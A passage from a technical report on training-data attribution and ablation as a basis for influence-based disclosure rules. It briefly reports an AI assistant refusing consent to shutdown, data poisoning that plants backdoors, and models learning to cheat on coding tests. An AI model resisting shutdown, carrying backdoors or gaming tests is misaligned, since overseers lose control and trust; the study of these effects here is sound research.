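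5. It scales the result to length 1. Otherwise long, irrelevant documents with large gradients tend to come out on top.

The score is the similarity between a document's list of numbers and the query's list, which is computed in the same way. Chang and colleagues stored lists for all 365 million passages of C4, about 160 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion parameters. The index filled 87 terabytes, or about 540 bytes per token, compared with 7 bytes for an index that only finds matching phrases. At the same rate, the invented corpus of 12 trillion tokens would need about 6,500 terabytes. A larger model might need longer lists, because the results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving when each list had 65,536 numbers.

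*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian by differentiating through the training run. Training consists of many small updates, and each depends on the weights of the examples in its batch. MAGIC starts with the finished model and works backward through the updates, calculating at each one how a slight change in an example's weight would have altered the final output. The sum over all updates is the exact slope. A slope still only approximates the effect of removing an example, so it would estimate that removing 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10 changes the mean by −1.5, when the actual change is −2.

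MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, and it must be rerun for each new output. For one output from a small image model, it took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. For many outputs, TRAK and EK-FAC are faster because their computing time barely grows with each one. MAGIC also needs a training process in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so developers may have to alter a standard training recipe.

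A disclosure rule might not need many queries. Since $f$ can be any smooth measurement, one pass of MAGIC could estimate influence on the average probability of refusal across a thousand requests. That would still require several extra training runs per behavior, which is a lot for a frontier model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed for large numbers of queries by running MAGIC on a few well-chosen combinations of queries and reconstructing the individual scores. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters.

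### Checking the estimates against real retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. They remove a random part of the training data, say 1%.
2. They train a model on the rest and measure the output.
3. They predict the same output by adding up the method's scores for the removed examples.
4. They repeat this for many random subsets and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the measured outputs.

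A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, MAGIC scored close to 1 when they removed 1% of the data, while TRAK and EK-FAC stayed below 0.4. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear estimate. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports a similarly low score of about 0.17 for TRAK on GPT-2 trained on a small set of Wikipedia text.

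Pre-training is harder to test because each subset requires pre-training another model. *STRIDE* (2026) reports the largest such test, with models of up to 1.38 billion parameters trained on up to 18.2 billion tokens. The researchers used 256 subsets of the data at each size and scored 500 queries. Their method beat every earlier method they compared it with and took 9.9 hours for the largest model. Some competing methods were too slow to finish at that size.

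A good score on this test would not be enough for disclosure. A rank correlation ignores the size of the predictions, and in Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments TRAK and EK-FAC got the size wrong by orders of magnitude. A rule that required disclosure of any source with an influence of more than one percentage point would depend on that size. The use of random subsets is also a problem because, if a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, a random 1% of it will include two or three of them. A method could therefore do well on the test without being able to predict the effect of removing all 250.

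### The largest models and corpora

| Work | Largest model | Training data covered | Check on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | A sample of about 5 billion tokens | None against retraining |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | The full 160 billion tokens | One extra training step |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | 2 billion | Fine-tuning data only | Retraining on subsets |
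| *STRIDE* | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens | Retraining on subsets |

The largest model studied with data attribution so far appears to have 70 billion parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) credits this scale to LoRIF, a method that compresses each stored gradient further. The largest corpus searched in full seems to be C4, which is one seventy-fifth the size of the invented corpus. Companies may have used larger models or corpora without publishing the results.

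Results from small tests do not always carry over to larger ones. Chang and colleagues tested how well TRAK could find the Wikipedia sentence that stated a given fact, using a measure that equals 1 if the right sentence always ranks first. TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 candidates per fact, but only 0.001 with 19.6 million. They traced most of the failure to the way TRAK computes its gradients and to its lack of the final scaling step, both of which TrackStar changes.

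### How widely influence is spread

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to test whether a model's answer depends on a few documents or on many. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the sequences they scanned accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Influence was therefore far from proportional to volume, but for most answers the other 99% of the data still contributed a large part of it. Grosse and colleagues call the measure crude because it ignores negative influence, and they suspect that it understates the concentration.

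Individual training sequences had little influence. On their scale, a sequence scores 1 if adding another copy of it would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight answers they plotted from the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1, an increase of about 11%. A list of the documents behind a typical answer would therefore be long, and it would differ from one answer to the next.

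The content of the most influential sequences changed with model size. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, including Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the largest model, the most influential sequence came from a science fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert.

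Grosse and colleagues take this and similar cases as evidence that the model was imitating characters in its training data, not planning. That fits the experiments in which stories about well-behaved AIs changed how models behaved. But Grosse and colleagues analyzed pre-trained models, so their results concern how the model became able to give such an answer, not why a finished assistant gave it.

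They also found that a sequence had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. For a query about the first president of the United States, a text that names George Washington before mentioning his office would have almost no influence, though a human reader would learn the same thing from either order.

### Documents that state a fact

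Chang and colleagues found that the documents that state a fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, are often not the ones that most influence a model to give that answer. For 5,415 facts, they compared TrackStar, which estimates influence, with BM25, a standard keyword search. A passage that stated the fact was in BM25's top ten results for 84.5% of the facts and in TrackStar's for 51.5%.

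They then trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average gain was 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90 points, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52.

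This comparison favors TrackStar somewhat, because a training step follows the gradient and TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients. It also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having included it. Still, many of the passages make sense as indirect evidence. For a question about a man's native language, one influential passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other passages, such as a web page that repeated "this entry is only available in English" many times, seemed to make a common answer more likely in general. A few were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia that came up for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

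The documents that state a fact and the documents that influence a model's answer overlapped more in larger models and after longer training. They still differed enough to matter for disclosure, because a rule based on influence could omit the encyclopedia that states a fact and name a website that only repeats the answer.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results from Ruis and colleagues, who studied models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. They found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. These figures don't show whether the method missed the right documents or the model learned the fact from other documents, so Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

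The researchers removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern, such as "There are few cars". They trained one model on the full data and another on what remained, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for those questions. Using models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the researchers then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

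The answer was as high as 86% for "there are" sentences, but at most 51% for questions with words like "which" and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and only 30% for reflexive words such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexive sentences every time. Some of the apparent misses by data attribution were reasonable, since "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

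Facts were also hard to trace, at 35% or less. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The method may have been partly right to rank so many sentences without both things highly. Removing the sentences that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned one, lowered the model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so much of what the model knew must have come from elsewhere.

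Retraining can also confirm that indirect evidence matters. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed influential sentences that did not contain the grammatical pattern they were studying. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this hurt accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. The check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, although the training data was tiny by commercial standards.

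### Why repeated information is hard to trace

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, such as a new programming function that always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned them from the documents the researchers had written.

When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test questions reduced TRAK's rate to almost zero. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout, but the invented functions had unique names, which made keyword search unusually easy.

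The loss function is part of the cause. If a model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss contains the factor $1-p$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The better the model has learned a fact, the smaller the gradient from the tokens it learned the fact from. Standard methods then combine this small gradient with the gradients of all the other tokens in the document.

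Yu and colleagues removed the factor by switching to a different loss, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple comparison of gradients then found all of the right documents, up from 1%. Changing the loss also improved predictions in a separate retraining test by a factor of up to 4.9. So some of the weak results come from fixable choices of method, at least for short facts in a fine-tuned model.

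The changes help a method find the documents that teach a model something, but they do not solve redundancy. If 50 documents teach the same thing, removing one may still have no effect.

### What influence functions really estimate

The influence function assumes that training reaches a unique minimum of the loss. Large language models have many equally good parameter settings, and developers stop training before reaching a minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downward in some directions, and in either case the derivation no longer holds.

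Bae and colleagues examined the resulting errors in 2022. As Grosse and colleagues describe it, they identified five sources of error and found that three of them dominated, all arising from these broken assumptions. They then worked out which question the usual formula does answer. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters of the finished model, and let $D_i$ measure how far a changed model's output on example $i$ has moved from the finished model's output. The formula estimates what happens to the parameters that minimize

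$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \varepsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

as $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero. In words, it estimates how the finished model would shift if someone adjusted it slightly on $z$ while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to where they were. The name for this is the proximal Bregman response function.

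This target supports the use of influence functions because it gives their estimates a precise meaning even for a model that has not finished learning. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against it and found that EK-FAC did about as well as a much slower standard method. But a developer that wants to know what would have happened without a dataset is asking about a training run that left it out from the beginning. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations inside a model during training, and they did not test how well the new target captures what people want to know.

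The choice of damping constant $\lambda$ also affects the estimate. In the example of the mean, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 changes the estimate from −1.5 to −1.0. In a model with billions of parameters, changing $\lambda$ can also change which documents rank highest. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that too small a value makes the estimates much worse, and note that the constant is hard to set without knowing the true answer. Other studies they cite found that accuracy depends on model size and training settings.

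Then there is chance. Developers initialize a model's parameters at random and shuffle its data, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of an estimate $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

A better method can shrink the first part. The second part is the variation between training runs, which no method that looks only at the data can predict. If removing a dataset lowers a refusal rate by one percentage point on average, but the rate varies by three points from run to run, the dataset's influence on any particular model is hard to state.

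One approach is to keep the starting point and the order of the data fixed, and to ask how this specific model would have turned out with different training data. This suits disclosure because a summary covers a specific model that the developer has put on the market. However, the developer must be able to replay its training run exactly, and must plan for that before training begins.

Different methods can also disagree, which would let a developer choose the method whose results it preferred. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture.

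Nearly all the evidence concerns facts, grammar and the prediction of ordinary text. Dispositions such as honesty may be harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Kowal and colleagues on the standard approach, which measures how training examples affect the loss on test examples. That approach found training examples that shared general concepts with the test instead of the trait under study. Measuring the effect on an output built around the trait worked better. Tracing what influenced a disposition therefore first requires a good definition of it.

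### Attribution without full access

An outside auditor might have a developer's training data but not its model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tests whether the auditor could train a substitute model on the same data and use it to calculate attribution scores. When the target was GPT-2, a substitute with two-thirds as many parameters did almost as well as GPT-2 itself, with a datamodeling score of 0.165 compared with 0.169. A substitute with 3% as many parameters scored 0.104.

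The substitute's architecture mattered more than its size. For a small image model, a deeper version of the same network scored 0.28, against 0.32 for an exact copy. A network with a different architecture, about as large as the deeper one, scored only 0.10. Training a substitute to imitate the target's answers made little difference. An auditor who knows the general architecture could therefore estimate influence without access to the model, although the scores for text were low to begin with. The researchers consider attribution infeasible when the architecture is completely unknown.

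One result raises doubts about what the scores mean. The researchers got a score of 0.182 using GPT-2 before it was trained on the dataset, slightly higher than the 0.161 they got after training. They present skipping this training as a way to save computing. But a document can't influence a model that hasn't trained on it yet, so the scores from before training must reflect how similarly the model processes the texts, not what it learned from them.

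In all of these tests, the outsider has the complete training data. The researchers justify that assumption partly by citing transparency laws such as the AI Act, but the EU's form does not require developers to provide any training documents.

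## Measuring influence by removing data and retraining

In an ablation, the developer measures the influence of some of the training data directly, by retraining the model without it and comparing the result with the original. A developer that can afford this does not need data attribution, but few can afford it at full scale, so most ablations use much smaller models.

### Running an ablation

1. The developer chooses a source and a behavior to measure, such as the score on a coding test.
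2. It removes the source from every stage of training, along with any copies elsewhere in the corpus. If a newspaper's articles also appear on other sites, removing only its own domain measures what the domain adds to those copies.
3. It decides what, if anything, fills the gap.
4. It trains several models with the source and several without it, each from a different random seed. The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the data.
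5. It compares the two averages.

Several seeds are necessary because of the chance differences between training runs. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models with 1 billion parameters three times on each of 25 corpora. For some corpora, scores on most tests varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If the standard deviation is $s$ and the developer trains $n$ models of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

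$$s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With $s = 2$ and three models of each kind, the standard error is 1.6 points, so an influence of 1 point would be indistinguishable from noise. Reducing it to 0.5 points would take 32 models of each kind.

### What fills the gap

Taking out a source also shortens the training, unless the developer puts something in its place. If $R$ is the replacement, the measured influence of a source $S$ becomes

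$$B(D) - B\big((D \setminus S) \cup R\big).$$

*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* compares two designs. In the "competitive" design, every model trains on 132 billion tokens in total, so more code means less ordinary language. In the "additive" design, every model trains on 132 billion tokens of language, plus up to another 132 billion of code. A model in the additive design cannot get worse merely from seeing less language, but adding code also makes its training longer. The researchers therefore also trained language-only models on the same total number of tokens.

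As an example with invented scores, suppose a model trained on 132 billion tokens of language and 132 billion tokens of code scores 60 on a reasoning test. A model trained on only the language scores 56, and one trained on twice as much language and no code scores 61. The influence of the code is then +4 points if nothing replaces it and −1 point if more language replaces it. Both figures are correct, and a developer could report whichever it preferred.

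The gain reported for a dataset depends on the baseline. For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 tested math datasets by training a model a little further on a mixture of the dataset and web text, then comparing it with the same model before the extra training. One synthetic set, CraneMath, raised the score on a test of competition problems by 18.5 points. For a set of question-and-answer pairs made from Reddit threads, Ai2 instead compared the result with equally long training on web text alone, and found a gain of 3 points on MMLU. The two gains are not comparable because the first also includes any effect of the web text.

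A developer could also replace a source with its nearest equivalent, such as pirated books with public-domain ones. That would show whether the model needed those particular books, which matters to someone negotiating a license. For a general disclosure, the best default is probably to fill the gap from the remaining sources in proportion to their use, because that keeps the length of training fixed. The choice of replacement makes little difference when the removed source is 50 million tokens scattered through a corpus of 12 trillion, but a large difference if those tokens make up half of a short final training stage.

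### Twenty sources at full scale and in miniature

Ai2 trained the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, in about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Testing the influence of 20 sources by removing each in turn requires training 20 more models, if one run of each is enough, with the original as the comparison. Using three random seeds for each model requires 62 more runs, including two of the original. Those 62 runs would take nine and a half years one after another on the same machines.

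Retraining small proxy models instead of the full model takes much less compute. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of either, so a proxy that uses 1% of the compute has a tenth of the parameters and trains on a tenth of the tokens. The developer also has to train proxies on the full mixture, because the original model can't serve as the comparison.

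| | One run of each | Three runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 20 extra runs, $55 million | 62 extra runs, $170 million |
| Proxies with 1% of the compute | 21 runs, $0.6 million | 63 runs, $1.7 million |

A model with 600 billion parameters trained on the invented corpus of 12 trillion tokens would need about 39 times as much compute as Olmo 3 and cost roughly $107 million per run at the same price per unit of compute. Three full-scale runs of each ablation would cost more than $6 billion. The proxies would cost about $67 million, or 63% of the cost of training the model once. That is a lot to spend on a disclosure form, but developers can use much smaller proxies if the results carry over to the full-scale model.

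### How well small models predict large ones

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and measured their losses on six test sets. They compared a small proxy model of 57 million parameters to a model of 760 million that used 175 times as much compute. $R^2$ measures how well a straight line through the small models' losses predicts the large models' losses, and 1 is a perfect fit. It was 0.99 for web text and HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning), 0.97 for two other tests, 0.89 for the Pile, and only 0.65 for SQuAD (a test of reading comprehension). An even smaller proxy, which used 1/370 of the large model's compute, also predicted poorly on TriviaQA, a trivia test.

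These correlations would probably be lower for an ablation, because removing one of 20 sources leaves most of the training unchanged, whereas a model trained only on Wikipedia differs greatly from one trained only on scientific papers.

The corpora in *DataDecide* are closer to that situation. They include the open corpus Dolma, both in full and with its code, its math and code, or its Reddit threads removed. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models of 14 sizes and measured how often comparing two corpora on small models correctly predicted which would be better for a model with 1 billion parameters. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters, which used about 2% of the larger model's compute, were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better than ranking the corpora at one small size.

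The training settings also matter. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on a web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version came out ahead. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on test data by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}^{\top}\nabla \ell_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,\nabla \ell_{\text{train}}^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell_{\text{train}}.$$

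The first term measures how closely the training data points the model toward the test data. The second depends on how sharply the test loss curves. Because it contains $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, it can outweigh the first when the learning rate is high. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend very low learning rates for proxies. With these rates, the rank correlation between proxies and a larger model whose settings were tuned separately for each dataset rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92 across 23 datasets.

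As part of the work on Olmo 3, *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a proxy model can be. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked data mixtures much as models with 1 billion did, with a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation fell to 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters.

None of these four comparisons used a target model with more than about 1 billion parameters. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a midtraining mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked well for a 16-billion-parameter model, but that is only twice the size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best mixture contained more factual text and less math and code as the models grew. A ranking of sources could therefore change between a small proxy and a much larger commercial model.

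### Abilities that small models lack

A small model may score no better than chance on a hard test whatever data it trains on. Researchers can sometimes solve this by replacing the count of correct answers with the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which may rise long before the model starts answering correctly. Using these probabilities from small models, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better corpus for larger models on two coding tests about 80% of the time, up from little better than guessing. For two math tests, the probabilities did not predict which corpus would lead to more correct answers in the larger models.

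A finer measurement can't help if the small model has learned nothing from the source. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training data, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped, and at a share of 20% the model still knew almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. With the share fixed, models learned very few of the biographies until they passed a certain size, above which they learned most of them.

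Gu and colleagues compare a model with limited capacity to someone packing a bag that is too small. The model stores whatever reduces its overall loss the most, so it learns common patterns of language before rare facts. A larger model has room for both. The smaller a source's share of the training data, the larger the model must be before it learns the source. Removing a specialist encyclopedia could therefore have no measurable effect on a small proxy model, even if the full-size model learns most of the encyclopedia.

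Proxies also have trouble with effects that depend on the absolute number of documents, not their share. If a proxy trains on a random tenth of the corpus, each source keeps its share, but 250 poisoned documents become about 25. That is too few to produce the backdoor in the poisoning experiments, so removing them would change nothing in the proxy. The developer could include all 250, but only if it already knew which documents to keep.

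These proxy studies measured losses and scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and code, but not dispositions such as honesty or a tendency to sabotage. It is not yet known whether a proxy can predict dispositions, and for some behaviors it almost certainly can't. A model too weak to solve coding problems will not learn to cheat on them in any sophisticated way, so researchers can't use it to predict how documents about cheating would affect a stronger model.

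### One document too many

Even perfect retraining of the full-size model can produce absurd results if the developer removes one item at a time. Suppose, for simplicity, that a backdoor appears exactly when the corpus contains at least 250 poisoned documents. Let the behavior $v$ be 1 if the backdoor works and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a backdoor needs at least 250 poisoned documents to work. If the training data contains 500, removing any one leaves 499 and the backdoor still works. Each document then has an influence of 0, and the influences add up to 0, even though removing all 500 would eliminate the backdoor. If the data contains exactly 250, removing any one eliminates the backdoor. Each document then has an influence of 1, and the total is 250 times the effect of removing them all.

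The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids both results. For a document $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ documents, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the difference document $i$ makes when added to the documents in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those documents come before $i$ when all $n$ documents are added in random order. So the Shapley value is the average difference a document makes over all possible orders.

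Under the simplified rule, a document makes a difference only if it is the 250th to arrive. The bracket is therefore zero unless $S$ has 249 members. There are $\binom{n-1}{249}$ such sets, which gives

$$\phi_i = \binom{n-1}{249}\,\frac{249!\,(n-250)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

| Poisoned documents | Influence of removing one | Sum of the single removals | Influence of removing all | Shapley value of each |
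|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 1 | 1/250 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/500 |

The Shapley values add up to 1 in both cases. Clean documents get a value of zero because adding them makes no difference in any order.

The same averaging resolves the earlier conflicts between sources. In the German-speaking backdoor, the poisoned and the clean number lists each get a Shapley value of 36 percentage points, instead of the full 72. Suppose two suppliers each provide half of a set of 200,000 books. If removing either half lowers the model's score by only 0.4 of the 4.5 points that the books contribute together, each half gets a Shapley value of about 2.3 points.

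### What Shapley values leave open

Shapley values divide credit among documents, but they do not predict the effect of removing documents. Each of the 500 poisoned documents has a value of 1/500, although a developer could delete half of them without any effect. A safety team trying to remove the backdoor needs to know how many documents it has to find, and it cannot get that number from the Shapley values.

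Computing the values also takes a lot of compute. Twenty sources can form $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations. Training a proxy on each with 1% of the compute of a full-scale run would take as much compute as about 10,000 full-scale runs. A developer could sample random orders instead, but 100 of them would still require about 1,900 proxies, or as much compute as 19 full-scale runs. Many of the combinations would be mixtures that nobody would use, such as code and recipes alone, and the developer would have to decide what replaces the missing data in each.

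Measuring influence also requires choosing which behavior to test. When Ai2 optimized its data mixture separately for question answering, math and coding, it got a different mixture each time. A Shapley value computed for one test doesn't measure the data's influence on the others.

The choice of groups may be the hardest problem. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two data providers, A and B, whose data is useful only in combination. Each gets half the credit. If A splits its data between two accounts, and all three parts are necessary, each part gets a third, so A gets two-thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no method can give every submitted account its exact Shapley value and also prevent providers from gaining by such splits. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind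 of split a "shell company attack" and proposes a modified Shapley value that resists it when the data itself stays the same.

In a payment scheme, A splits its data to earn more. Under a disclosure cutoff, a developer would split a source to make each part look less important. The two halves of the book collection are worth 2.3 points each, but ten equal parts would be worth 0.45 each, and a cutoff of 1 point would exclude them all. Burnat and Davidson suggest merging accounts with duplicate or very similar data before calculating the values. Merging would not catch a collection split into parts with different books, because without ownership records the ten parts look like unrelated sources.

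### Interactions and the order of training

Two sources interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For sources $A$ and $B$, the interaction is

$$v(A \cup B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing),$$

where $v(\varnothing)$ is the behavior of a model trained with neither. It is positive for the number lists, which work only together, and negative for the two halves of the book collection, which mostly duplicate each other. Twenty sources form 190 pairs, so checking them all by removing two at a time would take 190 more ablations, before counting any larger groups.

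Developers run into interactions between data sources in practice. Ai2 kept question-and-answer data out of the first stage of Olmo 3's training partly because such data has an outsized effect on test results and could distort the ablations of other sources. Chen and colleagues found, however, that the number of proxies needed to choose a good mixture grows in proportion to the number of sources, not the number of pairs. Developers apparently don't have to measure every pair if they only need average scores on broad tests, but with so few runs they could easily miss a backdoor that depends on two specific datasets.

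Influence also depends on when the model sees the data. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) found that one example's influence on another can peak at certain points in training and even change from helpful to harmful. For instance, a text about dogs might help a model with cats while it is learning what animals have in common, but later get in the way of telling them apart. Shapley values do not capture this because the random orders in their formula describe how the dataset is assembled, not the order in which the model trains on it.

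Researchers therefore have to specify the training stage from which they remove a source. A source that appears in both pre-training and midtraining has a separate influence in each, and the two may not sum to the effect of removing it from both. Proxy models may also go through the stages of learning at different times from the full-size model. *RegMix-D* (2026) reports that mixtures that change during training outperform fixed ones, and that the changes work better when they respond to the large model's progress than when they follow a schedule based only on proxies. Wang and colleagues did not test repeated data or planned changes in the mixture, both of which are common in commercial training.

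### The groups that ablation can measure

Deng and colleagues list the levels at which researchers measure influence, from single tokens and documents to groups of documents and whole domains, such as code or encyclopedias. Retraining works best for whole domains. A developer can reliably measure how a few dozen large sources or topics influence broad abilities, as long as proxies show those abilities at all and the effects are larger than the variation between seeds.

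Removing data and retraining can also measure the influence of an entire small dataset used in midtraining or fine-tuning. These stages are short enough to repeat with the full-size model, so the developer doesn't need a smaller proxy model. This is probably the best available way to measure effects on a model's dispositions, although it misses any influence that depends on later training.

Removing data and retraining cannot measure the influence of a single document. The effect is too small to detect by retraining with a few random seeds, and redundancy in the training data can make the results meaningless anyway. Estimating influence with smaller proxy models does not solve this. In Khaddaj and colleagues' tests with images, attribution scores from a network 1,000 times smaller were almost as good as those from the full-size one, but both were poor, with datamodeling scores of 0.19 and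 0.21.

### The tests that developers already run

Data teams at leading AI companies routinely train proxy models to decide what goes into a full-scale run, according to Wang and colleagues. Most keep the results private, but Ai2 has published its procedure:

1. It trains a "swarm" of proxies with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, all with different mixtures of the sources.
2. For each test $i$, it fits a formula that predicts performance from the list of shares $p$. In *Olmix*, the formula is $c_i + \exp(a_i^{\top}p)$, where $c_i$ and the list $a_i$ come from the swarm's results.
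3. It searches for the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any source too often.

Chen and colleagues recommend training at least $3(m+1)$ proxy models for $m$ sources. For 20 sources that is 63 models, the same number as in the ablation with three seeds, but these are so small that together they would take about 0.003% of the computing used to train the larger Olmo 3 model. In a test with 64 sources and topics, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture needed a third as many steps to reach the same performance as one trained on each source in proportion to its size.

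For midtraining, Ai2 tested datasets one at a time. In its standard test, it trained a model on 5 billion tokens of the dataset and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. It ran 80 such tests on 25 candidate sources of math and kept five of the sources. It then tested complete mixtures of 100 billion tokens in five rounds and fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains lasted.

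A disclosure rule could require results like these, since the developer already has them. Anyone with the fitted formulas could also roughly estimate the effect of removing any source by setting its share to zero, scaling up the others and reading off the predicted change. This estimate is less certain if every proxy trained on some of each source, as Chen and colleagues recommend for mixing whole sources, because no proxy then shows what happens when a source is missing. Ai2 chose its mixtures using tests of math, code and question answering, so its formulas could not predict how removing a source would affect the model's honesty or its willingness to refuse.

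## Writing and enforcing a rule based on influence

The EU's size rule for public data fits in a sentence: name every dataset that exceeds 3% of the public data in its modality. A rule based on influence could look almost as short:

> For each behavior in Annex A, measured with the tests in Annex B, a developer must name every source whose removal from training changes the result by more than one percentage point.

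This wording is an illustration, since nobody seems to have drafted such a rule. Most of the difficulty lies in the two annexes and in the words "source", "removal" and "changes".

### What the rule would have to define

The rule would have to define a "source", which could be a dataset, a supplier, a website or a whole kind of data, such as books. If developers can choose the definition, they can divide their data so that each piece stays below the threshold. The rule would also have to specify the stage of training at which a source is removed and what replaces it, because the choice of replacement can change the measured effect from a gain to a loss. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether developers must retrain a model to measure the change, and how large that model must be, or may estimate the change with data attribution. The errors in those estimates can be larger than the threshold.

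The measurement date matters more for influence than for a token count. An EU summary is due by the day the model goes on the market, and a developer can't measure influence on the finished model until post-training ends. California requires new documentation before each substantial update. According to Popular AI, this includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance. Such an update doesn't change the token count for the pre-training data, but it can change that data's influence, as later training did with the documents about cheating on coding tests. The developer would have to measure influence again for each update or publish figures for a model it no longer offers.

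### First on one test, last on another

Suppose a developer measures three of the sources in the invented corpus on three tests and gets these results, which are also invented:

| Source removed | Influence on coding | Influence on trivia | Influence on refusing dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code set | +30 | −1 | 0 |
| Public book set | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Documents on how an AI should behave | 0 | 0 | +12 |

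Each source ranks first on one test and last on another. If Annex B contained only the coding test, the developer would have to name just the code set.

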